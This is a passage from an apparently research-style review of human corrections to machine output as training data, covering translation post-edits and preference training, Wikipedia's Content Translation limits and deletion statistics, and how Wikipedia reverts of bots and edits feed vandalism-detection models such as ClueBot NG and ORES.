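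In every comparison, the human translations were the most varied and the raw machine output the least, with the post-edits in between. For English–German subtitles, the neural output was 12.2% less varied than the human translations, and the post-edits made from it were 4.2% less varied, so the editors restored about two-thirds of the lost variety. The figures for statistical systems were 9.6% and 3.5%. Neural output needed less editing than statistical output, but its post-edits were slightly less varied.

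Some of these comparisons are unfair. Volunteers may have written the human versions of the subtitles, whereas professionals did the post-editing. In another of Toral's datasets, the human translators had worked from a Czech original that was not the machine's input. His Chinese–English news texts have neither problem, yet their post-edits were still 4.8% less varied.

Toral cites an experiment by Fiederer and O'Brien in which participants compared translations of a software manual. They rated the post-edits higher for accuracy and the human translations higher for style, and chose the human translation as their favorite 63% of the time.

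Because of post-editese, a model fine-tuned on post-edits partly learns to imitate the system that wrote the first draft. Post-editese has more recently become a problem for testing too. Many automatic measures compare a system's output with reference translations. Professionals wrote WMT's 2025 references from scratch, but for the following year, WMT (2026) announced references made by post-editing machine output or by generating and selecting translations automatically. A measure that rewards similarity to a post-edited reference may favor systems that write most like the one the editor started from.

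### Edits as preferences

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger and colleagues argue that an edit is a preference by construction, because the editor writes the second version to improve on the first. They tested the idea on 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian triples from WMT, using Tower-Base, a multilingual language model. They replaced DPO with a related method called IPO. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected text, while IPO aims for a fixed gap, which they considered more suitable when the same text wins every time. Let h stand for the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO formula, before multiplication by β. It measures how much more training has raised the probability of the person's version than that of the machine's. IPO minimizes the average of

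> ( h − 1/(2β) )²

One variant, dCPO, adds a supervised term, like the combined loss in the previous section.

The best results came from supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits, followed by IPO or dCPO. Preference training mainly changes how the model ranks texts by probability. If both versions start with a low probability, the model can learn to rank the post-edit above the machine translation and still produce neither. Fine-tuning beforehand makes texts like the post-edits likely.

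Fine-tuning alone also raised the probability of the machine translation, which the model never saw in training, because it shares so many words with the post-edit. On the English–German test set, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the machine translation in 58% of edited pairs before fine-tuning, 62% after it, and between 69% and 70% when a preference step was added. On the Russian set, fine-tuning lowered the share from 59% to 57%, and adding dCPO brought it to 68%.

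The team measured quality with XCOMET-XL, a neural model that scores translations. The scores below are for the test sets and were computed without a reference translation.

| Translation | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translation | 92.78 | 93.07 |
| Human post-edit | 95.55 | 95.29 |
| Tower-Base, untrained | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| Fine-tuning only | 95.63 | 95.29 |
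| IPO only | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| Fine-tuning, then dCPO | 95.91 | 95.85 |

The Russian results show why the first step matters. The untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text, and IPO alone did not fully fix this.

The second step raised XCOMET-XL scores by 0.28 points for German and 0.56 for Russian. Both gains are statistically significant, but no human judged the translations. The team had also used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop training, which could favor the models on that measure. However, the second step also improved scores on MetricX, another scoring model.

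Automatic scores are least informative when every candidate is good. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, asked one linguist per language pair to rate five systems' translations of 200 texts. For English–German, the best automatic measure, an average of two XCOMET models, correlated at only 0.33 with the linguist's ratings. Its top choice was among the linguist's favorites 47% of the time. It's therefore hard to say whether a reader would notice Berger and colleagues' gains. The trained models' translations score higher than the professional post-edits, which could mean that they are better or that XCOMET gives their style higher scores.

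The more basic objection is that many edits are preferential, replacing one correct wording with another, as the French study showed. Berger and colleagues reason instead that the machine translations must have been erroneous, since they needed correction. IPO sets the same target gap for a preferential edit as for one that repairs a reversed meaning. The model therefore learns that a good translation is worse than the edited version, and the data don't mark the difference as a matter of taste.

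Preferential edits, which reflect an editor's taste, are mostly noise for the model when editors have different habits, because the edits conflict. But if the editors all follow one style guide, the model learns that guide, which may be what the client wants.

### Company terminology and repeated corrections

Terminology is the clearest case of a useful preferential edit, because a word can be correct German and still be wrong for a particular company. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) uses years of English–German post-edits from the software company SAP. SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations for "transfer", including "Übertragung" for a transfer of data and "Übergabe" for a handover of goods.

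The team selected 123,518 training examples in which the machine had used one translation from the dictionary and the editor had replaced it with another. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower on these post-edits. A second round of training combined supervised and preference objectives, each with one version that covered the whole sentence and another that covered only the terms.

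The test measured how often a model chose the same term as the editor. Random choice from the dictionary would match the editor 24.9% of the time. Tower matched 36.1% of the time before training and 53.7% after the first round. The full combination in the second round raised this to 56.3% without a significant loss in general translation quality, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary fine-tuning in the first round. Supervised training on the terms alone reached 56.1%, though that gain was not statistically significant and general quality fell. The preference training may therefore have contributed little to the choice of terms.

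GPT-4.1 used a valid term 86.9% of the time without a dictionary in the prompt and 98.2% with one, but its agreement with the editor fell from 43.5% to 37.1%. The dictionary only lists the permitted words, so it could not replace the edits, which show which word people choose in a given sentence.

None of these systems should be expected to reach 100%. The team notes that SAP's professional editors differ in the terms they use, so some of the "errors" are sentences in which another editor would have chosen the model's term. The team did not measure how often two editors agree, so it is unclear how much room for improvement is left. The training data also omits sentences in which the editor kept the machine's term. Those sentences are evidence about the right choice too, and without them the model is trained on each term mainly in sentences where the older systems got it wrong.

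FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* describes a competition in which systems used a glossary to correct English–Turkish translations of scientific texts. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at the full correction task, but the models were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

Most post-editing datasets consist of separate sentences, which hides how often an editor makes the same correction. APEX-VW keeps seven whole documents about "virtual wards", which provide hospital care at home. The documents total 42,108 English words. Two linguists edited them in Trados Studio, a common translation program, and a third proofread the results and made the terminology consistent.

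In one document the term appears 35 times, and ModernMT's main translation was "sala virtual". The linguists preferred "unidad de hospitalización virtual" and had to make the change wherever the term came up. In another document, DeepL translated 219 of 254 occurrences as "sala virtual", 15 as "unidad virtual" and the rest in various other ways, so the editor had to make them consistent.

Changing "sala virtual" to the preferred term takes three word edits each time, and the change occurs some 30 times. By a rough estimate, this one decision accounts for a quarter or more of all the editing in the ModernMT document, whose edit rate was only about 6%. In a dataset of separate sentences, it would appear as that many independent corrections, and a model trained on them might learn little except one hospital term. Someone building a training set would do better to count the decision once, or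 to keep the document whole and train a system to apply the first correction to later sentences.

Whole documents also make oversights easier to spot. If an editor changes a term in 30 sentences and leaves it in one, the editor probably missed it. In a collection of shuffled sentences, that one would look like evidence that the editor approved of the machine's term.

### Why automatic correctors change too much

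Even after training on all these corrections, an automatic post-editor may rewrite translations that were already good. This over-correction is a long-standing problem, and it gets worse as translations improve. According to Lavie and colleagues, neural post-editors improved the output of statistical systems but at first had trouble improving neural output. In 2024, post-editors based on language models did improve neural translations. A year later, most of the translations came from language models, and the post-editors again had trouble improving them.

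The 2025 test had 6,000 segments in six language pairs. Only two of the six submitted systems raised the average score on COMET, another neural quality measure, and they gained just 0.020 and 0.003 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The winner used a language model to translate the source again, using information about the first translation's quality, which is closer to retranslation than to editing. One system from the translation company Phrase had instructions to correct only errors. It improved the Icelandic translations, which had more room for improvement, but lowered the average score for the other five languages.

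These particular systems relied on prompts, so post-edits cannot fully explain their overediting. But training on post-edits also encourages it. Editors changed nearly every segment in WMT's English–German set, and a system trained on such data will learn to change nearly every translation. Preference training does not correct this, because unedited segments have no effect on it, so only the supervised part of training can teach a system to leave good translations unchanged.

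Preferential edits make the problem worse because the reasons for them don't appear in the source or the translation. A system can learn to spot a wrong number by comparing the two texts, but it can't learn from them why an editor changed "begin" to "start". From thousands of such changes, it can learn only that editors often replace correct words.

The same correcting habits do more damage when the machine translation is better. Suppose a corrector repairs 60% of faulty sentences and spoils 10% of good ones. If half of 100 sentences are faulty, the corrector repairs 30 and spoils 5. If only 10 are faulty, the corrector repairs 6 and spoils 9. The corrector is equally skilled in both cases, but the client would be better off leaving the second text unedited.

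Some measurements exaggerate the harm done by automatic correction. Kanojia and colleagues found that the unedited machine translation scored better than all three of their correction systems on three of four language pairs. But their reference translations are post-edits of the same machine output, so they share most of its words. A system loses points if it repairs an error with wording that is as good as the editor's but different, while a system that changes nothing loses few points if the editor changed only a few words. The COMET scores at WMT 2025 did not depend on a reference, and most systems there still failed to improve the text.

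An obvious remedy is to decide first whether a translation needs editing. The 2026 WMT evaluation has no correction task and instead asks systems to identify error-free segments, which someone could publish without further work. Identifying them is also difficult. In Kanojia and colleagues' tests, the correlation with human ratings within each language pair averaged 0.67 for the best quality estimator and 0.62 for GPT-5.5. A filter based on such scores would send some good translations to the corrector and let some bad ones through.

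## Wikipedia's Content Translation tool

Volunteers on Wikipedia also correct machine translations, using a tool called Content Translation. The tool shows the original article beside the new version, which it usually fills with a machine translation, paragraph by paragraph. The translator edits this draft and publishes it as a new article. Translators have created more than 2 million articles this way, according to *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles Created through the Content Translation tool* (Velaga, 2024), an analysis for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia.

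### What the tool stores

For each section of an article, the tool saves the source text, the machine-translated draft and the text the volunteer published. The Foundation releases this data for dozens of language pairs as dumps, which are large files that anyone can download.

Wikimedia's developers track their work on a site called Phabricator. One task there, *Content Translation Parallel Corpus API and Dumps have different data*, reproduces the data for "Gradient boosting", an article about a machine learning method. A volunteer translated the article from English into Spanish in 2017, starting from a draft by Apertium, an older program that translates by rules. Apertium translated "machine learning" as "aprendizaje de la máquina", which the volunteer changed to the usual "aprendizaje automático". It also translated "gradient boosting" as "el gradiente que aumenta" (the gradient that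 increases), which the volunteer corrected in one paragraph but missed in another.

In the same article, the data lacks the machine's draft of one paragraph, but the volunteer's text has an "explicit regression gradient that increases the algorithms", with the same mistranslation of "boosting". That text very likely began as machine output too, so a missing draft doesn't prove that a person wrote the paragraph.

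The other gap is text that people accept unchanged. The volunteer published Apertium's heading "Uso" (usage) as it was, but the tool stored no user version of it, and the dumps leave out any section without one. Older dumps therefore make volunteers look like heavier editors than they were. The API, which lets programs query the data directly, includes such sections, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the volunteer didn't use them. One developer thought that the tool's second version had fixed the problem by saving the user's text even when it matches the draft.

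The dumps come as JSON, with or without the page's formatting, and as TMX, a standard format for exchanging translations. A test run in July 2016, described in another Wikimedia Phabricator task, produced 51,032 drafts, with a file for each of the larger language pairs and one for all the rest. Volunteers were publishing about 2,000 translations a week then and about 5,000 a week in 2022 and 2023, so the collection should now be many times larger.

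Developers of translation systems can also get the data from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts. *OPUS Wikimedia Parallel Corpus* (Tiedemann, 2024) lists that copy's license as CC BY 4.0, which requires users to credit the source. Wikipedia's own articles have a stricter license, CC BY-SA, which also requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, so anyone planning to redistribute the data should check which license applies. An ordinary translation model trains on pairs of source text and finished translation, so it does not use the machine drafts that make this collection unusual.

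### Limits on unedited machine text

The tool measures how much of the machine's draft the translator has left unmodified. It originally warned about any paragraph with more than 80% unmodified text. Developers raised this threshold to 85% in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adjust default paragraph limit for MT from 80% to 85%* because the warning often appeared on paragraphs that users had reviewed properly. By default, the tool also blocks publication of any article with more than 99% unmodified text.

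A 99% limit blocks little except unedited machine output. Half of the translations in Velaga's data kept at least 82% of the machine's text, and a quarter kept at least 92%. The median time from starting a translation to the last change was 13 minutes.

Some Wikipedias have stricter settings. A list on Wikimedia Phabricator includes tasks to set the limit at 70% for Chinese, Assamese, Indonesian and Telugu. The system also considers whether the user has had a translation deleted in the past month and how many paragraphs are still mostly machine text. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would combine these factors in one formula:

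> limit = i − D × i/3 − P × i/6 + P × (r/p) × i/12

Here i is the wiki's normal limit. D is 1 if the user has had a translation deleted in the past month and 0 otherwise. A paragraph is problematic if over 85% of the machine's text is unmodified. P is 1 if at least two paragraphs are problematic and 0 otherwise. The number of problematic paragraphs is p, and r is the number of those that the user has marked as reviewed.

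For a Catalan translation with five unedited paragraphs, the limit would fall from 99% to 82.5%. Marking all five as reviewed would raise it to 90.75%. An Indonesian translator who did the same after a recent deletion would face a limit of 40.8%, compared with the normal 70%.

### Edits made to pass the limit

Like HTER, these percentages measure how much someone changed, not whether the changes were needed. The problem became obvious on Indonesian Wikipedia in 2019, when its editors asked the Foundation to turn off machine translation (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Remove Machine Translation from Content Translation on Indonesian Wikipedia*). One administrator said that in an article on John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry, the machine had turned "Brown's party of 22" into a political party called "Brown 22". The administrator also argued that users could change enough words to pass any limit and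 still publish an awkward, inaccurate article.

The Foundation kept machine translation but lowered the Indonesian limit to 30%. At first the calculation was faulty, and the administrator managed to publish articles after changing only one or two words. Once the calculation worked, the limit also blocked work that translators considered finished, and the developers proposed raising it to 40%.

One editor got around the limit by adding the word "test" many times to a paragraph, publishing the article and then deleting the extra words. Only one of the seven articles he had recently made with the tool had passed the limit. He recalled that the others had about 40% to 50% unmodified text.

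The tool apparently saves the user's text at the moment of publication, since the save and publication times are identical in the data for "Gradient boosting". The dumps may therefore contain the added "tests" as human corrections, while their removal appears only in the article's ordinary revision history. A developer can easily filter out a word repeated twenty times, but synonyms that a translator swapped in to get under the limit would be much harder to detect because they look just like preferential edits.

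The Foundation later relaxed the limit to 70% and compared two six-month periods. Administrators deleted 13% of the translations (134 of about 1,000) from January to June 2019, and 3% (19 of 607) from August 2019 to January 2020. The deletion rate for other new articles stayed at about 8%, and the developers concluded that the limit was keeping out many bad translations.

The first period includes about two months when the limit was stricter than in the second, which weakens the comparison. The improvement also didn't last. *Deletion statistics comparison*, a page where the Foundation's analysts publish quarterly figures, shows that administrators deleted 80 of the 296 Indonesian translations from the last quarter of 2022, or 27%, compared with 17% of other new articles.

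### Which translations get deleted

Velaga analyzed about 500,000 translations that volunteers published in 2022 and 2023. Administrators deleted about 3% of articles made with the tool and about 12% of other new articles. The gap is similar in the quarterly figures from 2021 on. In the second quarter of 2024, the rates were 4.7% and 11.5%, and a translation campaign on Uzbek Wikipedia probably raised the first rate. Volunteers there published 15,340 translations that quarter, and administrators deleted 2,036 of them.

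This is weak evidence that the translations are good. A topic that already has an article in another language is probably suitable for an encyclopedia, whereas new pages in general include jokes, advertisements and people's first experiments.

When the translation was the user's first edit, the deletion rate was 23%. Velaga points out that newcomers may do just as badly without the tool. Experience also explains much of the difference. In a regression that controlled for the user's experience and the other recorded factors, a first edit raised the probability of deletion by only 43%. According to Wikipedia's page on the tool, English Wikipedia has suspended it for newer editors.

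The surprising result concerns the amount of editing. The table gives averages for users who had edited before.

| | Deleted translations | Kept translations |
|---|---|---|
| Text modified by the user | 34% | 25% |
| Unmodified machine text | 61% | 72% |
| Length of the source article | 17,144 bytes | 13,234 bytes |
| Length of the translation | 6,063 bytes | 7,087 bytes |
| User's translations in the previous 15 days | 301 | 73 |

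Deleted translations contained more human work. This also held for first-time editors (32% against 25%) and in the regression.

But the effect in the regression is very small. By its coefficients, going from the editing levels of a typical kept translation to those of a typical deleted one raises the odds of deletion by about 5%, which would turn a 3% chance of deletion into roughly 3.15%. The effect is statistically significant mainly because there are so many translations.

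Users with more than 5,000 edits may account for much of the gap in the averages. Their deleted translations were on average 55% human-modified, compared with 25% for their surviving translations, and were a third as long as the surviving ones. In the other four experience groups, the gap in modification was 1 to 7 percentage points. Velaga suggests that the most active users may publish weaker translations during campaigns that reward quantity.

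### Why deleted translations had more editing

Velaga comments that people's edits might not improve a translation. Editors may have made the drafts worse, but this seems the least likely explanation. The researchers in the French study of abstracts corrected far more mistakes than they introduced, and Wikipedia's volunteers would have to be much worse editors to do more harm than good on average.

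A more plausible explanation is that difficult texts need more editing. If the machine's draft is poor, the translator has to change a lot and will probably still leave more errors than if the draft had been good. The regression can't rule this out because it includes the length of the source but no measure of the draft's quality.

Translations between languages for which the tool offered no machine translation had a deletion rate of 9%, compared with 4% for the rest. The difference could mean that a machine draft helps, or that these languages have fewer experienced translators. The 9% figure is also based on fewer than 5,000 translations.

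The limits could also produce the pattern by making deletions lead to more editing. The rules on *Deletion statistics comparison* call for a stricter limit on a wiki where administrators delete a large share of the translations, so translators there have to modify more of each draft. A 70% limit would have blocked more than half of the translations in Velaga's data as they stood. The system is also stricter with users who have recently had a translation deleted, and they are presumably more likely to have another one deleted. The regression includes neither the wiki's limit nor the user's earlier deletions.

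Researchers could use the dumps to test these explanations directly. Bilingual reviewers could rate the machine's draft and the published version of the same paragraphs without knowing which was which. If editing usually raised the rating, and poor drafts had received the most editing, the difficulty of the texts would be the better explanation.

### Deletion depends on patrolling

All of this assumes that administrators delete bad translations and keep good ones. But they can only delete what they or other volunteers have noticed, and patrolling, the checking of new pages, varies greatly between wikis. Administrators deleted 7.4% of 97,000 translations on Wikipedias ranked 11th to 20th in size, but only 1.6% of 145,000 on those below the top 50. Velaga thinks this is likely because small wikis have too few active editors to keep up with new articles, and perhaps also because they have lower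 expectations.

The Indonesian administrators had made the same objection five years earlier, when a developer cited a low deletion rate as evidence that people were using machine translation well. They replied that they had missed many bad translations. The developer then checked two weeks of translations and found that 60 of 116, or 52%, were still marked as unchecked (the developer wrote 36%). An administrator answered that pages without the mark hadn't necessarily been checked either. One prolific translator had worked unnoticed for a long time, until the administrator came across her poor article on Vichy France and then deleted several others.

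Deletions can therefore come in bursts that have little to do with a change in translation quality. On Javanese Wikipedia, administrators deleted 18% of the translations from the second quarter of 2021 and 96% of those from the third (101 of 105). A single careless translator or determined administrator could explain the increase.

Even patrollers who open a page may judge it by what is easy to see. Velaga classed an article as standard quality if it met at least five of six criteria: a length of 8 kilobytes, seven sections, four references, two internal links, an image and a category. Administrators deleted almost none of the 112,000 translations that qualified, compared with 5% of the others. None of the criteria measures whether the translation is correct, so a long, illustrated article can still mistranslate a band of raiders as a political party.

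Uneven patrolling might also contribute to the result about editing, if translators on closely watched wikis edit more. The regression adjusts for this only roughly, by sorting the wikis into five size groups.

The wikis with the fewest patrollers may also depend most on machine output. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in many languages for signs of Content Translation or bots. It flagged 41.5% of the Swahili articles and no more than 7% in most European languages.

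Newer tools make the shortage of reviewers worse. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) studied WikiVault, which editors of Korean Wikipedia use to draft translations with a language model. The tool increased the amount of text that needed review, but the community's reviewing capacity did not grow to match. If patrollers check a smaller share of new articles, the deletion rate can fall even while the translations get worse.

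For training data, a translation that survived on a small wiki should count as unlabeled unless there is evidence that somebody checked it. A deletion is more informative, but it applies to the whole page, so it doesn't show which sentences were wrong or whether the translation was the problem.

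## Wikipedia reverts of bots and the models trained on reverts

Wikipedians correct single edits by reverting them far more often than they delete whole articles. Bots, programs that edit from their own accounts, both revert edits and have their own edits reverted. Reverts have also supplied much of the training data for the models that help volunteers find bad edits.

### Finding reverts by hash

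A hash is a short string computed from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts practically never do, so comparing hashes quickly finds matching versions. The widely used Python library mwreverts goes through a page's versions in order and checks each new hash against the recent ones, according to its manual, *Detection*. When it finds a match, it records a revert and marks every version in between as reverted. By default, a revert can span at most 15 versions.

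Here is an invented page with five versions and shortened hashes:

| Version | Text | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge opened in 1932. | a41 | Restored later |
| 2 | The bridge opened in 1832. | 7c0 | Reverted |
| 3 | The bridge opened in 1832 and is 503 meters long. | e95 | Reverted |
| 4 | The bridge opened in 1932. | a41 | Revert |
| 5 | The bridge opened in 1932 and is 503 meters long. | 2d8 | No match |

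Version 4 has the same hash as version 1, so the program marks versions 2 and 3 as reverted. That label is right for version 2, which introduced the wrong date. Version 3 added a correct length, which was removed only because the editor who added it had overlooked the wrong date. Version 5 restores the length, but its full text matches no earlier version, so version 3 is still marked as reverted. A model trained on these labels would learn that adding the length was a mistake.

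A more careful editor would have fixed the date and kept the length. The page would then have gone from version 3 directly to the text of version 5, and the program would have found no revert. The method misses partial reverts like this one, as well as rewrites, in which an editor replaces a bad passage with a better one. Both resemble a translator's post-edits more closely than full reverts do.

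Hash matching misses a full revert if the editor changes one more word before saving. Wikimedia's *Research:Revert* page cites a 2007 study by Kittur and colleagues, which suggests that hash matching detects 94% of reverts. It also cites later work by Flöck and colleagues, who compared the texts and found 12% more full reverts than hash matching did, as well as partial ones. Comparing texts takes much more computation.

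The 15-version window prevents a different mistake. If a page was blank for a minute in 2008 and a vandal blanks it again today, a program without a window would mark everything written since 2008 as reverted. Other kinds of matches also need to be sorted. *Research:Revert* cites an analysis by Kiesel and colleagues in which 6% of hash matches only returned to a blank page or repeated the previous version. In another 9%, editors undid their own work, and 11% belonged to edit wars, in which editors keep reverting each other.

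Newcomers undo their own edits about as often. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined 12,666 article edits by newcomers that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers reverted 1,375 of these (11%) themselves, and most were fixing small slips or had only been testing. Wikipedia's software has automatically tagged reverted edits since 2020, but the tag doesn't record who reverted the edit or when, so the researchers still had to search the page histories.

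Many researchers also ignore reverts that come more than 48 hours after the edit. *Research:Revert* justifies this with a 2013 finding that nearly all reverts on English Wikipedia come within that time. But xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, used hashes to count 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia projects. Only 55% of the reverts came within 48 hours, and 13% came after more than a year.

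A time limit can also cause a program to miss reverts if it applies to the age of the restored version. If a vandal defaces a page that nobody has touched for a year and someone repairs it a minute later, the restored text is a year old, so a program that keeps only the last two days of hashes will miss the revert. In xcollazo's test on one day's 174,012 edits to English Wikipedia, a search limited to 48 hours of hashes found 3,491 reverts, and one with no limit found 8,931.

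### Reverts between people and bots

Only some of these reverts are people correcting machines. A person may revert a bot, a bot may revert a person (usually to remove vandalism), or one bot may revert another. To separate these cases, a researcher needs a reliable list of bots, which is hard to get. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, started with 6,627 accounts that had some form of "bot" in their name or an official bot status, and kept 1,549 after checking the user pages. Searching by name also misses bots without "bot" in their name, such as ArticleGrinder.

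People are less likely to revert a bot's edit than another person's. In most of the 13 language editions that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, the reverts of bots came mainly from other bots. English and the Romance languages were exceptions, with other bots responsible for less than 20%. (The article's main text cites the same data for a different quantity, the share of bots' own reverts that undo another bot, so this figure needs caution.)

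### The dispute over fighting bots

The best-known result in *Even Good Bots Fight* is that, in roughly the first ten years of English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. In 46% of bot pairs, each had reverted the other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues described sterile "fights" that could last for years, and the press reported on them.

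The totals look less striking when compared with the number of edits. Bots edit far more than people do, and only 0.2% of their edits reverted other bots, while 7.9% of people's edits reverted other people. Tsvetkova and colleagues say that the higher count doesn't mean that bots fight more.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, objected to calling most of these reverts fights. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and they looked up what the bots had been doing. One supposed fight took place on a redirect, a page that only forwards readers to an article's current title. In February 2009 someone renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, putting spaces around the dash in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect. Seven months later someone else removed the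 spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect to match.

The redirect now had exactly the text it had before Xqbot's edit, so the hash method counts DarknessBot as reverting Xqbot. But both bots were running the same code and each edit was correct at the time, so any disagreement was between the two people who chose the titles.

To see how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in articles from seven language editions up to 2016. They sorted the reverts using over 60 patterns in the edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to a change, and checked random samples by hand. About 96% were routine maintenance of redirects or of links between language editions. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit.

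The largest episode came in March 2013, after the period covered by the original study, when Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Addbot was removing language links from articles because a central database, Wikidata, now held them. Wikipedia's bot approvals group had approved the task in advance.

Geiger and Halfaker also found that in 94% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page. This is consistent with the earlier study's figure of 46% of pairs, because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair if each bot had reverted the other on any page. Two bots that tidy redirects on thousands of pages will eventually revert each other, even if they never do so on the same page. The two teams agree on much of the evidence. Tsvetkova and colleagues had also traced most of the reverts to language-link bots, and believed that the conflict had ended with the move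 to Wikidata.

Some reverts between bots were real conflicts. Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other 41 times between 2010 and 2012 over how to write a link, until someone told the developer. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II still labeled its edits "Rescuing 1 sources". Sorting edits by their summaries can therefore misclassify them, because a broken bot may leave the same summary as a working one.

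Geiger and Halfaker estimate that genuine conflict accounts for at most 4% of the reverts, and most likely about 0.5%. The lower figure counts only cases where bots reverted each other more than once on the same page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert. It excludes cases where one bot malfunctioned and another cleaned up after it once, so the share of reverts that fixed an error could be somewhat higher than 0.5%, though still small.

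A revert can therefore follow from a new title, a new policy or a new database, even if nothing was wrong with the edit it undoes. Slow reverts are especially doubtful evidence of error. In xcollazo's data, the 30 wikis where the largest share of reverts came in a later month than the edit are all editions of Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary. That share is at least 96% in each of them, which link maintenance by bots would explain. Someone building a training set of errors would do well to leave out reverts between bots and treat very late reverts as unlabeled.

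### How people correct ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot on English Wikipedia, offers much clearer examples of people correcting a machine. A neural network scores new edits, and the bot reverts those that score above a threshold. When a person overrules it, the correction triple consists of the edit, the bot's decision and the person's decision. The triple contains no rewritten text, so the data suits training a classifier rather than a model that writes.

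The bot's operators set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, which is the share of good edits that the bot wrongly reverts. In a discussion on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one of the developers gave the rate as 0.25% and said that the bot was eliminating over 50% of vandalism. The maintainers later lowered the rate to 0.1% and estimated that the bot caught about 40% of vandalism at that setting.

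Suppose that 5,000 out of 100,000 edits are vandalism. At the older setting, the bot would correctly revert about 2,500 of them and wrongly revert 238 good edits. At the newer, stricter setting, it would correctly revert 2,000 and wrongly revert 95. The stricter setting would therefore wrongly revert 143 fewer good edits but leave another 500 acts of vandalism for people to find.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is easy to misread. It means that the bot reverts one in a thousand good edits, not that one in a thousand of its reverts is wrong. In this example, 95 of its 2,095 reverts would be wrong, or about one in 22, because good edits far outnumber bad ones.

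The developer said that most of the wrongly reverted edits were poor in some way and shared traits with vandalism. Such edits are hard to label. If a newcomer adds a clumsy, unsourced sentence in good faith, the bot is wrong to treat it as vandalism, but an experienced editor might have removed it anyway.

People can report a wrong revert, and ClueBot NG's review interface passes the filtered reports to trusted reviewers. The finished reviews can go back into training, and the developers designed the interface to be the network's main source of data. Reviewers also judge randomly chosen edits, which matters because reports come only from people who notice the revert and complain, and a newcomer whose first edit is reverted may leave instead.

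The page history would be a poor substitute for these reviews. If someone restores an edit that ClueBot NG removed, that person may be an experienced editor overruling the bot or the vandal trying again, and both cases produce the same sequence of hashes. If nobody notices a wrong revert, the good edit stays in the history as a reverted one, and a model trained on reverts would learn ClueBot NG's mistake as if it were a human judgment.

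### ORES and its two kinds of label

Wikimedia's scoring service ORES, launched in 2015, scored edits but did not revert them. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) explains that volunteers were meant to use machine learning on their own terms and to treat a classifier as provisional and open to criticism, like any encyclopedia article. Developers of other tools could use the scores with their own thresholds.

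Volunteers who look at an edit before reverting it can use a much lower threshold than a bot that reverts by itself. Wikimedia Phabricator's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives an example from an early version of the English model for damaging edits. With the threshold at 0.148 out of 1, the model flagged 91% of the damaging edits, and patrollers could skip 74% of all edits. If 5% of edits were damaging, fewer than one in five of the flagged ones would be. That is acceptable for patrollers, but a bot that reverted every flagged edit would mostly undo edits that weren't damaging.

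Some ORES models were trained on labels from page histories, which recorded whether somebody had reverted an edit. Others were trained on labels from volunteers, who looked at a sample of edits and judged whether each one damaged the article and whether the editor meant well.

Reviewers who label edits by hand can distinguish a vandal from a newcomer who breaks a table by accident, but a revert looks the same in both cases. They also judge every edit in the sample, including those no patroller saw. When labels come from the revision history instead, unnoticed vandalism counts as a good edit. Wikipedia's translated articles have the same problem on wikis with few patrollers.

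Reverts need no extra labeling and exist in every language. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to ORES that learned from reverts and covers 47 languages, far more than ORES did. The team filtered the data heavily, removing bot edits and edit wars, among other things. Mistakes like ClueBot NG's, where a bot wrongly reverts a person's good edit, can remain in the data unless the filter also checks who made the revert.

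Models of this type, which Wikimedia calls revert risk models, estimate how likely other editors are to revert an edit. A sound edit to an article on a disputed border may still be very likely to get reverted. The developers knew that reverts were only indirect evidence. In a project description on Wikimedia Phabricator, they call reverts implicit feedback and propose a web app where patrollers could rate the model's recommendations, which would give the developers hand labels again.

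### Bias against newcomers and unregistered editors

A model trained on reverts can rate edits as riskier when they come from people whom patrollers watch closely, even if those people edit no worse than others. Suppose that 10% of edits are damaging among both registered and unregistered editors, but patrollers catch 90% of the damage from unregistered editors and only 45% of the damage from registered ones. The revert rates will be 9% for unregistered editors and 4.5% for registered editors. A model that uses registration status as an input will rate unregistered editors as twice as risky. If patrollers use its scores to decide what to check, they will watch unregistered editors even more closely.

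Hiding the editor's status from the model helps only partly, because newcomers' typical formatting mistakes also reveal it. Hand labels can be unfair too, since a reviewer who can see that an edit came from a new account may judge it more harshly.

Trokhymovych and colleagues found their model more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of contributors. But any fairness test that takes reverts as the truth can miss bias in the reverts themselves. If patrollers have been reverting good edits by newcomers, a model that flags those edits will be scored as correct.

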